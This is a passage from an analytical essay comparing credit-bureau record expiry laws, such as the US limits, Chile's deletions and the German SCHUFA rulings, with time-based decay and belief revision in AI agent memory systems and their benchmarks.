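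After allowing for basic facts about each person, a hidden flag was strongly associated with later credit trouble but did not predict how the person would do at work. American employers also screen applicants in many other ways, so they may have relied little on the flag. The Swedish defaults were more recent and the Swedish workers less firmly attached to the job market, which may explain the different result.

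Dobbie and colleagues' comparison suggests that an agent should limit some beliefs by use as well as by age. If Ines once missed several bills, that may be worth knowing when she asks for a household budget, but the agent has no reason to bring it into a job application, even on the day it learns about the bills. An expiry date alone would leave the belief available for job applications for months, then remove it from budgeting as well.

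### When other people pay

Deleting a record about one borrower can change what lenders think of another. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants have an old default and a 30% risk of defaulting again, while the other 80 have a 5% risk. If the old defaults are deleted and lenders can no longer tell the two groups apart, every applicant appears to have a 10% risk, which is a third of the true risk for the 20 and twice the true risk for the 80.

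In 2012, a measure in Chile forced credit bureaus to stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, or 21% of adults. Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018) studied its effects in *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information*. In theory, such a deletion can raise or lower total borrowing, depending on how much defaulters and people with clean records want to borrow as the terms change, and on what each group costs lenders. In Chile, former defaulters borrowed more. People with clean records borrowed less if lenders could no longer distinguish them well from defaulters, and total borrowing fell.

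In 2017, US credit bureaus removed court judgments and other public records, except bankruptcies, from their reports. According to *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, people who lost a record this way were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Their card limits and card debt both rose by 6%. Credit also shifted among people who had never had such a record, away from groups in which the records had been common and towards groups in which they had been rare, because lenders who can't see a person's record judge that person by similar people.

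An agent also falls back on what is typical of a group when it resets a belief to the base rate, but the harm falls on different people. If Ines's agent forgets that she likes terse answers, she gets worse answers, while other users are unaffected. The strongest objection to deletion in credit markets, that honest borrowers pay for it, therefore doesn't apply, but the person whom expiry is supposed to protect bears most of the harm.

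### When forgetting a default makes people try harder

Elul and Gottardi (2007), in *Bankruptcy*, examined whether forgetting defaults can be worthwhile despite its drawbacks. In their model, entrepreneurs need a series of loans for risky projects, and lenders can't fully tell which entrepreneurs are safe or see how hard they try. A default damages an entrepreneur's reputation, and the law determines whether lenders may remember it.

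In an invented example, careful work costs an entrepreneur 5 and raises her chance of success from 60% to 90%. It is worthwhile only if a failure would cost her more than about 17 in future credit. If her clean record is worth 40, careful work saves her 12 on average, more than it costs, so she takes care. Once she has defaulted and every lender knows it, another default might cost her only 4 more. Careful work would then save her 1.2 on average, less than it costs, so she stops taking care.

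If the law deletes a borrower's default from her record, lenders group her with safer borrowers again, which gives her a reputation worth protecting. But deletion also makes a first default less damaging for everyone. If it reduces the value of a clean record from 40 to 24, careful work still saves 7.2 and people keep taking care. If the value falls to 10, careful work saves only 3, and everyone stops taking care.

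Elul and Gottardi concluded that the best law prescribes some forgetting if borrowers are patient enough and low effort is not too wasteful. They also found that the government has to enforce it, because no lender would agree to forget. That fits the American law, which exists because lenders would otherwise keep using the records.

Neither incentive has much force with a personal assistant. Ines does not behave well to protect her reputation with her agent, and a penalty could not have deterred her low mood in March. The closest parallel is a person trying to change a habit. If Ines gave up smoking, relapsed in February and tried again in June, an agent that kept planning for another relapse might discourage her, and a clean slate might help. But she can ask for one. Borrowers need a law because lenders resist forgetting, whereas the agent in a well-designed product has no reason to refuse.

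These incentives would apply if the agent worked for someone other than the user. A shop's customer-service agent, for example, might record that a buyer returns a lot of goods and offer her worse terms. She would then have a reputation to protect, and the shop would have a reason to keep the record for as long as it had any predictive value.

### Six months or three years in Germany

European courts have had to separate the two purposes of expiry when deciding how long SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, may keep its records. On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in joined cases C-26/22 and C-64/22, which concerned people whose remaining debts a court had discharged at the end of insolvency proceedings. Germany's public insolvency register shows such a discharge for six months, but the credit bureaus' code of conduct let them keep the record for three years.

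The court held that a credit bureau breaches the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, if it keeps a record of a debt discharge longer than the public register does. CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) summarises the reasoning. A discharge is meant to let people re-enter economic life, so it is of existential importance to them, but bureaus still count it against them. After six months, the debtor's interests outweigh the public's interest in access, and the bureau must delete the record as soon as possible. The court left it to the German court to decide whether a bureau may hold a parallel copy during those six months.

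The German legislature limited the public record of a discharge to six months so that people could start again, and a private copy kept for three years would have defeated that purpose. This reasoning applies even if the discharge still predicts missed payments after six months.

On the same day, in case C-634/21, the court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated individual decision, which the GDPR prohibits in principle, if clients such as banks give the score a determining role in granting credit. The prohibition therefore applies even if every input is recent.

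heise's *Credit data storage* describes someone who failed to pay three debts on time between 2019 and 2021 and settled them up to 21 months late. SCHUFA kept the records after payment and told companies that the risk of default was "very critical". An appeal court in Cologne awarded the debtor €500. It reasoned that the public register of debtors deletes an entry once the debt is paid, so SCHUFA had to do the same.

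Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned that decision on 18 December 2025, in case I ZR 97/25. Creditors had reported these debts to SCHUFA directly, so SCHUFA was not keeping a public record for longer than the register did. The court held that a code allowing bureaus to keep settled debts on file for three years generally strikes a fair balance. The period drops to 18 months if the person had only one such debt, the creditor reported its payment within 100 days, and the public registers show nothing else against them. A debtor can still argue that special circumstances call for a shorter period, and the judges sent the case back to Cologne to consider whether this debtor's circumstances did.

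Freshfields' *Federal Court of Justice strengthens credit risk management with landmark data retention* (2026), a law firm's briefing for businesses, explains the distinction by the purpose of each record. The public record of a discharge exists to give debtors a fresh start, whereas creditors report missed payments so that other businesses can judge risk. Appeal courts including OLG Nürnberg (2025) and OLG München (2026) have followed the ruling.

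The three-year period can be defended on grounds of accuracy. A lower court, LG Nürnberg-Fürth (2025), had accepted statistical evidence that people who settle a missed payment remain significantly more likely to miss another during those three years. That supports keeping the record for at least three years, but it doesn't establish when to delete it. If the risk is still higher in the fourth year, accuracy alone would favour keeping the record, perhaps at a lower weight. The 18-month rule is easier to defend on these grounds. One bill paid within 100 days is weak evidence of a bad payer, so the code treats it differently from several unpaid bills.

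The German three-year period also starts later, when the person settles the debt, so someone who takes two years to pay has the entry on file for about five. The American period for a debt in collection starts at the original default, whether or not the person ever pays.

### The records behind the deleted records

In July 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA keeps old entries in a separate archive after the normal period ends. Ernicke's *Schufa* reports the company's explanation that the archived data do not affect current scores. SCHUFA says it uses them to calculate what score a person would have had at an earlier date, and then checks whether that score would have predicted their later payment problems.

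noyb, a privacy campaign group, called this unlawful and sent SCHUFA a formal warning in August. It objects that the company merely hides data it has described as deleted, uses them in tests for its customers, and leaves them out when people ask for a copy of their records. SCHUFA considers the archive lawful and said it would defend it in court, according to MLex's *Schufa defends controversial credit database despite Noyb allegations* (2026). By September a lawsuit looked likely, as ntv's *Schufa droht Klage wegen "Schattendatenbank"* (2026) reported.

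Whatever the courts decide, the dispute shows a conflict between two purposes of expiry dates: keeping reports accurate and giving people a second chance. To find out whether three years is the right period for accuracy, a bureau must know what happened to people with older records. But an archive linked to named people undermines the second chance, because someone may later use the data for something else. A provider of AI agents would face the same conflict if it kept expired beliefs about users to measure its decay rates. It could ask a sample of users for permission, or keep only counts of how many beliefs of each age proved true.

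### Whose file it is

A second chance matters in credit because the borrower wants a loan, while the lender wants to avoid a loss. The lender may be right that a nine-year-old bankruptcy raises the risk, but the law still removes the record so that one bad period does not follow someone for life.

An agent should serve the person it remembers. If a belief about Ines is still true and useful for helping her, deleting it to give her a second chance only makes sense if she wants that. She may well want it, for instance after a divorce or an illness she would rather not hear about again. Another user might be glad that the agent remembers his illness when he asks about a new medicine. Unlike a legislature, the agent can ask each user what they prefer.

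Accuracy is the main reason to expire most of what an assistant infers, and the credit periods are a poor guide to it. The seven- and ten-year limits are compromises between lenders and borrowers over unpaid debts, and would keep a mood on file for years after it had passed. The case for using expiry to give people a second chance becomes much stronger if an assistant's beliefs reach an insurer, an employer or a landlord. The memory then works like a credit file, and the company or person reading it may have an interest in keeping an old belief that the user would want removed.

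## Time-based decay in agent memory

Legislators set the time limits for credit bureaus, but developers of agent memory choose their own, and many have borrowed them from research on how people forget. Decay has had less attention than storage and search. A survey of 435 papers on always-on agents, quoted in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026), describes the field as concentrating more on accumulating and retrieving information than on "governing, recovering, or relinquishing it".

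### Two designs from 2023

*Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated village whose characters run on a language model. Each character's list of experiences soon becomes too long for a prompt, so the software scores every memory and includes only the highest-scoring ones. The score is the sum of relevance, importance and recency, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Relevance measures how closely the memory matches the present situation. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when the memory forms (2 for cleaning a room, 8 for asking a crush out). Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every simulated hour since the software last retrieved the memory, which gives it a half-life of about 5.8 simulated days.

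This decay affects only the ranking and never removes a memory from the list. An old memory can still earn two of the three points, so a nut allergy recorded in April could well reach the prompt in December if the user asked for a cake recipe. If a character did nothing for a month, the rescaled scores would not change, because every recency value would shrink in the same proportion.

A month later, Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, brought in the forgetting curve of Hermann Ebbinghaus, a psychologist who memorised lists of nonsense syllables in the 1880s and measured how much he had lost after various delays. Their version is

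R = e^(−t/S)

where R is retention, t is the time since the system last recalled the memory, and S is the memory's strength. S starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to it and sets t back to zero. If t is in days, a memory that comes up once has a half-life of about 17 hours, and one that the system has recalled nine times has a half-life of about a week.

Zhong and colleagues designed their model of forgetting to make a companion chatbot seem more natural, and called it "exploratory and highly simplified". They tested the chatbot on ten days of invented conversations with 15 virtual users, too short a period to show whether old facts still held. Others have since copied the model with even less testing. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) adopts it, with t in days and a cut-off below which the system drops the memory, but its experiments did not simulate the passage of time and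 so did not test the forgetting.

### What a forgetting curve measures

Ebbinghaus's curve describes how a learner forgets nonsense syllables, which can't go out of date, so it doesn't account for changes in the memorised material itself.

Anderson and Schooler's work suggests that a decay curve is somewhat useful for deciding which memories an agent should keep easy to retrieve. Mem0's *Memory eviction and forgetting in AI agents* similarly distinguishes storage strength, which does not decay, from retrieval strength, which does. On that account, forgetting makes a memory harder for a person to retrieve but does not erase it. A developer who follows the analogy with human memory closely would therefore lower a record's rank over time without changing the agent's confidence in it.

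Problems arise when a system uses the same number to decide both what to believe and what to delete. In most of these designs, retrieving a memory strengthens it. Suppose Ines asks every week when she should leave for work. Each time, the software retrieves "cycles to work" and strengthens that belief, although she has been taking the train since September. The belief gets stronger without any new evidence because the agent counts its own use of the belief as support.

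Some designs also copy the effect of emotion on human memory. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) calculates a memory's strength from how often it has been accessed and confirmed, and how important and emotional it is. Of these, only confirmation bears directly on whether the memory is true. Counting emotion may well have the wrong effect for beliefs about a user, since it would strengthen the memory of a low mood, which is one of the first things an agent should stop assuming.

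*ZenBrain* (2026) uses a similar emotional factor. Its test measured how retrievable 1,000 stored facts remained over 30 days. With the plain Ebbinghaus curve, retrievability reached zero by the seventh day. On a scale where 1 means perfect retention throughout, that curve scored 0.396, the full system 0.499 and no decay 1.000. Because the test measures only retention, a system that never forgets will always score highest. The paper defends the full system's lower score by pointing to the risk of recalling false memories with high confidence, but none of its experiments measures that risk or compares the system's curve with human forgetting.

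*Hierarchical Memory for High-Efficiency Long-Term Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) objects that forgetting-curve methods ignore changes in the user's interests and preferences. Its system keeps the curve but adjusts a memory's weight according to how the user reacts to an answer that drew on it. Approval raises the weight, a rebuttal lowers it, and without a clear reaction the weight follows the curve. A rebuttal is evidence about the user, while a retrieval is not. But the user has to notice the mistake and bother to correct it, and Ines might just ignore a cycling time she no longer needs.

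### FadeMem

Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, worked out the analogy in more detail. Each memory has a strength between 0 and 1, which falls with its age t in days:

strength = initial strength × e^(−λt^β)

The system sorts memories into a long-term and a short-term layer by importance, a score that combines relevance to the recent conversation, frequency of access and newness. The share of its strength that a memory loses each day falls with age in the long-term layer, where β is 0.8, and rises with age in the short-term layer, where β is 1.2. More important memories also have a lower λ, so they fade more slowly. The system deletes a memory when its strength falls below a cut-off or when it has not been accessed for too long.

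With λ at its base value of 0.1 and importance at zero, the half-life is 11.25 days in the long-term layer and 5.02 days in the short-term layer. A memory would rarely have the 11.25-day minimum, because the system demotes unimportant memories to the short-term layer. Half-lives in actual use would be longer, but how much longer depends on a setting whose value the paper doesn't give.

The system assigns the two decay shapes by importance. A daily commute comes up often, so a belief about it would score as important and decay slowly, even after a change of job made it false. The shapes would make some sense if strength stood for the chance that a belief is still true. The long-term shape would suit a mixed pool of traits, as power-law decay does, and the short-term shape would suit a condition such as a cold, which becomes more likely to end with each day.

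Wei and colleagues tested the system on 30 days of simulated conversations. It kept 82.1% of critical facts, including the user's preferences and constraints, using 55% of the storage, while Mem0 kept 78.4% using 100%. This is a good result for storage, but it doesn't show that the system forgot the right things. The score doesn't distinguish lost facts that were still true from those that had expired, and 30 days gives preferences little time to change.

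The experiments also don't show whether decay helped, because Wei and colleagues did not test a version with only the decay switched off. On a benchmark of long conversations, the full system scored 29.43 on questions that required combining several facts. It scored 13.63 without the step that merges related memories, 19.45 without the two layers, and 22.88 without the step that resolves contradictions.

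### The settings in current products

SurrealDB, a database company, sells an agent memory that gives each fact an importance score, which affects how prominently the fact features in retrieval. *Caching and invalidation*, a page in the product's documentation, describes a decay schedule for three categories of fact. Once a day, the software multiplies the scores of "context" facts, which come from passing conversation, by 0.95, and those of "knowledge" facts, which come from documents or deliberate entry, by 0.995. "Identity" facts, which include the user's preferences and lasting attributes, don't decay. These rates give half-lives of 13.5 days for context and 138 days for knowledge.

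Context facts also have a hard expiry of seven days. An hourly job then gives them an end date, after which they are no longer used to answer questions about the present but remain available for questions about the past. By then a fact's importance has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.35, so the daily decay has little effect compared with the expiry.

How long the software remembers something about Ines depends on the category it assigns. Her low mood in March would probably count as context and be gone within about a week, which is about right. She mentioned her allergy in passing while asking for a recipe. The software would keep it indefinitely if it filed it under identity, but under context the allergy would expire in a week, and the history would wrongly show a date when it ended. Preferences never fade in this scheme, whereas Salesforce lets preferences fade and keeps profile facts for good.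 Neither company has published evidence for its choice.

SurrealDB records when the software retrieves a fact but doesn't raise the fact's importance as a result. This avoids a common mistake, because an agent can't prevent a false belief from decaying by using it.

Amazon's approach is more elaborate, and customers have to install it themselves. AgentCore, the company's platform for running agents, applies time limits to its short-term session records and extracts lasting insights into a separate long-term store, according to AWS's *AGENTPERF03-BP01 Implement tiered memory management systems*. The long-term store has no built-in automatic deletion. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Designing lifecycle policies for AgentCore memory* reproduces a guide to adding it by three Amazon employees, Sah, Sehwag and Albanese. They had seen a customer-support agent treat a billing dispute as active four months after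 it was resolved.

Their nightly routine first deletes every memory older than 90 days. It then scores the rest:

score = 0.4 × e^(−kd) + 0.35 × e^(−ka) + 0.25 × (n/50, up to 1)

Here d is days since creation, a is days since the last access and n is the number of accesses. A developer sets k through the parameter pruneDays, which is roughly how many days an unused memory takes to fall below the threshold of 0.3. The suggested values range from 7 for a real-time support bot through 45 for a general assistant to 180 for a legal adviser. They are based on the pace of the business, such as how quickly support tickets close, which is sensible for a support bot but has little to do with a person's traits.

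The default is also stricter than its name implies. For a memory that the agent has never used, the third term is zero, so its score starts at 0.75 instead of 1. If the formula treats the day of creation as the last access, the score falls to 0.3 after about 34 days instead of 45.

Before deleting low-scoring memories, the routine sends them in batches to a language model, which merges each batch into one summary. Since the system generates creation dates itself, the summary presumably gets a new one. The system could then treat an old belief as new without any new evidence for it. A developer could prevent this by giving the summary the date of its oldest source.

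Sah, Sehwag and Albanese recommend asking the agent the same questions before and after a run to check that its answers haven't got worse. This catches a schedule that removes too much, but catching one that removes too little would also require questions about things that are no longer true. For low-volume agents such as personal assistants, they suggest starting with only the time limit and the handling of deletion requests. They also recommend different limits for different kinds of memory, such as 30 to 60 days for summaries and 6 to 12 months for facts and preferences, but the code they supply has a single limit. At its default setting, that limit would delete the record of Ines's allergy in July even if the agent had used it every week.

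| Schedule | What falls with time | Half-life without use | Does retrieval renew it? | What happens in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Generative Agents* | Rank | 5.8 simulated days | Yes | The record stays |
| Zhong and colleagues | Retention | 17 hours after one mention, if time is in days | Yes | The system forgets the record |
| Wei and colleagues | Strength | At least 5 days at default settings | Yes | Deletion |
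| SurrealDB, context facts | Rank | 13.5 days | No | Closed after 7 days, kept in history |
| SurrealDB, knowledge facts | Rank | 138 days | No | The record stays |
| HKU SPACE AI Hub (Amazon's guide) | Relevance score | 26 days for the two time-based terms | Yes | Merging, then deletion |

None of the decaying numbers in the table is the probability that a belief is true, and none decays towards a base rate. Several of the schedules still delete or close records based on these numbers or on age alone. This amounts to judging whether the beliefs are true, and nobody has checked those judgements.

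### A separate lifespan for each fact

In *Some Memories Must Fade*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) of Samsung Research America ran the fullest test so far of whether facts need different decay rates. They studied memory held in a model's weights, which normally has no separate entries for a decay schedule to act on, so they divided an adapter, a small add-on to the network, into locations that fade at different speeds.

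- When a new fact arrives, a router assigns it to two of the adapter's 32 columns, which allows 496 possible addresses.
- A controller, a small network with two million parameters, decides whether to store the fact, how many training steps to spend on it (20 to 150) and which of five time constants to give its columns, from 25 to 20,000 days.
- As time passes, the numbers in each column shrink by a factor of e^(−days/τ), where τ is that column's time constant.
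- When a question comes in, the router finds the columns, and a second adapter reads what is left. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh trained it to answer "Unknown" if the trace is weak.

The controller learned by imitating an "oracle", a hand-written rule that uses the actual length of time each fact will stay true. The controller has to predict this from the fact's wording, the user's history and the state of the columns.

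For the test, the language model Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote 909 simulated lives, each covering 700 to 1,500 days. The right answer to a question was the fact's current value if the fact was still valid, and "Unknown" if it had expired. The table compares the system with a version limited to one decay rate. Both used a perfect router, which always finds the right columns.

| Kind of fact | How long it holds | Share of stored events | Share of questions | Accuracy, one rate | Accuracy, separate rates |
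|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, such as a profession | 90 to 3,650 days | 27% | 47% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Routine, such as a regular café | 2 to 21 days, but it recurs | 41% | 24% | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Contested, such as a current project | Until the user revises it | 21% | 11% | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Transient, such as today's lunch | 1 to 10 days | 8% | 9% | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| One-off, such as a booked holiday | 15 to 90 days | 4% | 9% | 0.47 | 0.68 |
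| Average of the five | | | | 0.48 | 0.60 |

The oracle scored 0.65 on the same average, so the controller came fairly close to what the storage allowed. The system scored 0.56 with a router that had to learn where facts belong. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh also tested three continual learning methods, which try to teach networks new things without erasing old ones. The best of them recalled valid facts 82% of the time, but all three had an abstention score of 0.00 on expired facts because they had no way to let facts lapse.

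Separate rates improve recall of the four kinds of fact that change, but worsen recall of stable facts. The system correctly answered only 33% of questions about stable facts that were still valid, compared with 55% when it used one rate. This happens because facts share columns, and each new fact overwrites the time constant of the columns it uses. A user's profession can therefore decay as quickly as what they ate for lunch. In a sample of 56 questions about valid stable facts, the version with the learned router's correct answers came an average of 18.5 days after the last write, and its incorrect answers an average of 537 days after.

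When each column kept the longest time constant it had ever received, the system recovered about 13 points of recall on stable facts, but short-lived facts stopped expiring and the average fell to 0.45. Reserving a second set of 32 columns for long-lived facts worked better. It raised recall of stable facts to 70% and the average to 0.63, but doubled the memory used per user.

How much the separate rates help also depends on the weight given to each of the five kinds. A plain average, which counts lunches as much as professions, puts the separate rates 12 points ahead. Weighting each kind by its share of stored events narrows the gap to about 3 points (0.60 against 0.57). Weighting by share of the questions in the dataset puts the single rate slightly ahead, at 0.55 against 0.54. Neither weighting describes real use, because Vijayvargiya and Lokesh designed the mix of questions as a stress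 test. But a developer whose users mostly ask about lasting facts would gain nothing from this system without the extra columns.

A text memory that stored dated sentences and used a trained manager to update them scored 0.55, nearly the same as the fully learned system's 0.56. A text-based system given each fact's true lifespan scored 0.64 with a small model and 0.82 with a large one. The large model scored only 0.53 when it had to estimate the lifespans itself. Storing facts in weights seems to matter much less than having accurate lifespans.

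### Can an agent tell how long a fact will last?

Most products set the decay rate by the kind of fact, which assumes that a fact's content reveals how long it will last. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh estimated that content alone could explain at most about 36% of the variation in stability in their data (an R-squared of 0.36). Their trained predictor reached an R-squared of 0.22 on sentences it had not seen. The variation that content could not explain came from differences between users, since the same sentence was a lasting fact in one simulated life and a passing one in another. For example, "I work as a teacher" could come from someone who changes role every few months or from someone who has taught for 20 years.

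This is an argument against fixed categories, though content was still the most useful information the controller had. Removing it lowered the average from 0.60 to 0.47, while removing the user's history lowered it only to 0.58, partly because the columns contain traces of what the user said before.

The figure of 0.36 also depends on the simulator. Gemini wrote the lives to patterns that Vijayvargiya and Lokesh had specified, such as a habit that collapses after five days or a move to a new place every six months. The figure would have been lower with more varied patterns and higher with less varied ones. The main experiments also replaced names with placeholders, so that "I work as a judge" and "I work as a lifeguard" looked alike. Real people's words might reveal more, but measuring how much would require records of real people. Such records are hard to get because privacy rules limit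 their collection and nobody notes the day each fact about a person stops being true.

Some of the labels are also questionable. In one published example, a user says she had lunch with Sarah at a certain restaurant. Twelve days later, the test question is where she had lunch with Sarah, and the only answer marked correct is "Unknown". The lunch did happen there, but the benchmark treats the fact as expired because it is no longer useful, so an agent that remembered it accurately would lose a point. The system therefore earns part of its score on transient facts by forgetting things that are still true.

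A smooth decay formula can be misleading about how long a model will recall a fact. In a further experiment, the researchers switched from fixed sentence templates to ordinary language. The averages barely changed, but memories no longer faded gradually. With 150 training steps per fact, the model recalled 96% of facts when 90% of the trace remained, 19% when 70% remained and none when half remained. For a column with a time constant of 400 days, recall would still be nearly perfect after six weeks and mostly gone after five months, although the underlying numbers have a half-life of 277 days. A developer who wants memories to last a given time in such a system has to measure how long facts can be recalled, because the formula gives only the decay of the underlying numbers.

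### Delete, archive, abstain or ask

Once an agent decides that a belief has expired, it still has to do something with the record. The most drastic option is deletion, which *Selective Forgetting* (2026) uses. It stores memories as a network of linked points and removes obsolete or little-used ones, along with their links, while preserving the structure of the rest. Deletion saves space and gives the user the most privacy, but it is the only option that a developer can't reverse after finding that the decay rate was wrong.

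SurrealDB archives its closed facts instead. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* forgets more gradually, in five stages from active through warm, cold and archive to forgotten. A memory with a strength of ten days stays active for about two days, enters the archive stage after 16 and counts as forgotten after 30. Sah, Sehwag and Albanese advise archiving the originals in high-stakes fields, because a model that merges five memories into one can lose details. An archive protects the user less than deletion does, because someone may later find another purpose for it, as with SCHUFA's old entries.

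Answering "Unknown" is honest, but it suits some beliefs better than others. It does no harm if Ines asks whether the agent thinks she is still feeling low. If she asks for a cake recipe and the agent treats her allergy as unknown, it is safer to ask her before suggesting walnuts. Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?*, published in October 2026, lists revalidation as a separate operation alongside remembering, retrieving and forgetting. Of the four, only asking brings in new evidence, but it takes up the user's attention.

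*What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026) introduces a more flexible kind of archiving. Its system, RD-Forget, keeps everything the user said and decides separately for each question which facts the model may see. If Mira changes jobs from Acme to Beryl, a question about her current employer should draw only on the Beryl record, but a question about her previous job needs the Acme record. Deleting the Acme record would make the second question impossible to answer.

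For every question, a language model extracts the relevant facts from the history and files each one in a slot defined by subject, relation and scope, such as Mira's employment. A newer fact replaces an older one only within the same slot, so Mira's new job replaces the old one but not the location of Beryl's office, even if the agent learned that location years earlier. Replaced facts become eligible again when a question is about the past. The system then passes up to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) of the chosen facts to the model that writes the answer.

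Li and Li compared it with two other memory systems on 264 questions, using four language models, and it came first in every combination. They then tested it with GPT-5.6-Luna, removing its parts one at a time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Version | Long conversations | Updated facts | Chains of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91.9 | 93.6 | 74.0 |
| Replaced facts stay in use | 68.6 | 60.3 | 51.0 |
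| Facts selected without seeing the question | 77.9 | 82.1 | 56.0 |
| No grouping into slots | 86.0 | 89.7 | 64.0 |
| Only directly matching facts kept | 87.2 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Replaced facts can't return | 88.4 | 91.0 | 65.0 |

Leaving replaced facts in use lowered scores the most on all three sets of questions. This was a harsh test, because the old values had the same "active" label as the new ones. For questions about the present, no variant showed the model both values with the older one marked as out of date, which might have worked nearly as well as hiding it. In a separate run, the full system scored 89.5 on conversations and 77.0 on chains of facts, so gaps of two or three points may be chance. The same model family also graded two of the three sets.

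Rereading the history for every question takes a lot of computation, and the amount grows with each month of use. The performance gap between the first and third rows suggests how much rereading helps. Condensing the history before the question is known requires predicting which facts will matter later, and so does deleting by age or rank.

However, RD-Forget drops a fact only when a newer one fills the same slot, no matter how much time has passed. It would update Ines's commute if she mentioned the train, but she never does, and it would keep "is in a low mood" until she said she felt better. A developer could add a decay schedule that lowers confidence in a belief while Ines says nothing more about it, then treat the belief like a replaced fact once confidence falls below the threshold for use. The agent would stop relying on the belief for questions about the present but would still have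 it if Ines asked how her spring had been.

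## Revising a belief when evidence changes

A decay schedule responds only to the passage of time. If Ines had broken her leg in May, she would have stopped cycling to work that day, but an agent whose beliefs have a half-life of 180 days would still have been planning bicycle rides in July. The same agent would lose confidence in her nut allergy after eight months without a mention, even though she is still allergic. Anything the user says that bears on a belief is usually a better guide than the belief's age.

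Such news can reach the agent in three ways. Ines might write that she now takes the train to work, which directly contradicts the stored belief. She might ask which rail pass is cheapest for someone who travels in five days a week. This is an implied contradiction, because the question is about her commute but doesn't mention the bicycle. Or she might ask how to shower with a leg in plaster. This is a knock-on change, because the news is about her health and the agent has to work out what it means for her commute.

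Systems such as RD-Forget replace an old fact when a newer one fills the same slot, so they handle direct contradictions well. They can also handle the rail pass question if the model assigns it to the commuting slot. The broken leg belongs in a different slot, so it would not replace the old fact about the commute.

### Changes that nobody announces

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios built around implied contradictions and knock-on changes. In each one, a simulated user says something that supports a belief and later says something that undermines it, without referring to the earlier statement. Unrelated conversations surround the two statements, for a total of up to 150,000 tokens.

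Each scenario is followed by three questions, for a total of 1,200. In the cycling example, one question is whether the user still commutes by bicycle. Another is a request for a maintenance plan, based on the old belief that the user rides every day. The last is a request for a commute plan for the week, where the model has to account for the change without being reminded of it.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the systems, with implied contradictions first in each pair and knock-on changes second. LightMem and Mem0 are existing memory systems, and CUPMem is Chao and colleagues' own prototype. All three ran on GPT-4o mini, an older model that scored 8.7% without any of them.

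| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17.0 / 3.5 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 22.0 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
| CUPMem | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

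Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the existing systems, usually recognised an outdated belief when asked about it directly, but usually accepted the same belief when the question assumed it. Almost every system did worse on knock-on changes than on implied contradictions.

LightMem gave most of its wrong answers even though it had retrieved the new evidence. That evidence was among the retrieved records for 77.5% of the direct and false-premise questions. When LightMem had it, it still answered 56.1% of the direct questions and 99.0% of the false-premise questions incorrectly. The problem began when the system stored the new evidence. It found the old record among its three closest matches 60.5% of the time, but classified only 3.3% of those old records as needing an update.

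The false-premise questions are the weakest part of the test. If Ines herself asked for a maintenance plan, saying she rides every day, her request would be newer evidence than the broken leg, and the agent would often be right to believe her. Without those questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro averages 71.8% and CUPMem 63.8%, so CUPMem's lead depends on them.

Some conclusions the test marks as correct are also uncertain. In one scenario, a user who had got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors. The expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday in Arizona. Every scenario also contains an outdated belief, so the test wouldn't penalize an agent that distrusted all old beliefs, including ones that are still true, such as that a user has a nut allergy.

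The scores are probably becoming outdated. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 44% as expired and another 34% as weakened. Most of the expired findings concerned capability failures that newer models no longer show. The strongest models Chao and colleagues tested date from early 2026, so their results can't establish how well models from December 2026 would do.

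### Life events and the tastes they change

A more recent test by Li and colleagues includes newer models. Their survey of 160 people set the rate of change for their simulated users. They wrote 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 of those users, each of whom had six months of conversation. One user likes Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and prefers direct frameworks, though she never restates her preference. When she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model must choose among five replies, including one that suits her old preference.

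Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models, at 52.8%. All 25 were less accurate on preferences that had changed than on those that had not. When they were wrong, they chose the old preference more often than if their errors had been evenly spread.

Ten models scored below the 20% that guessing would give. Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without seeing the history, so the correct reply is one that models tend not to choose by default. A model that learned nothing from the history should therefore score below 20%.

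Li and colleagues found that two of the newest models did no better when given only the relevant conversations, so the length of the history did not explain their errors. Adding one sentence that stated the change, which the models otherwise had to infer from an event, raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points.

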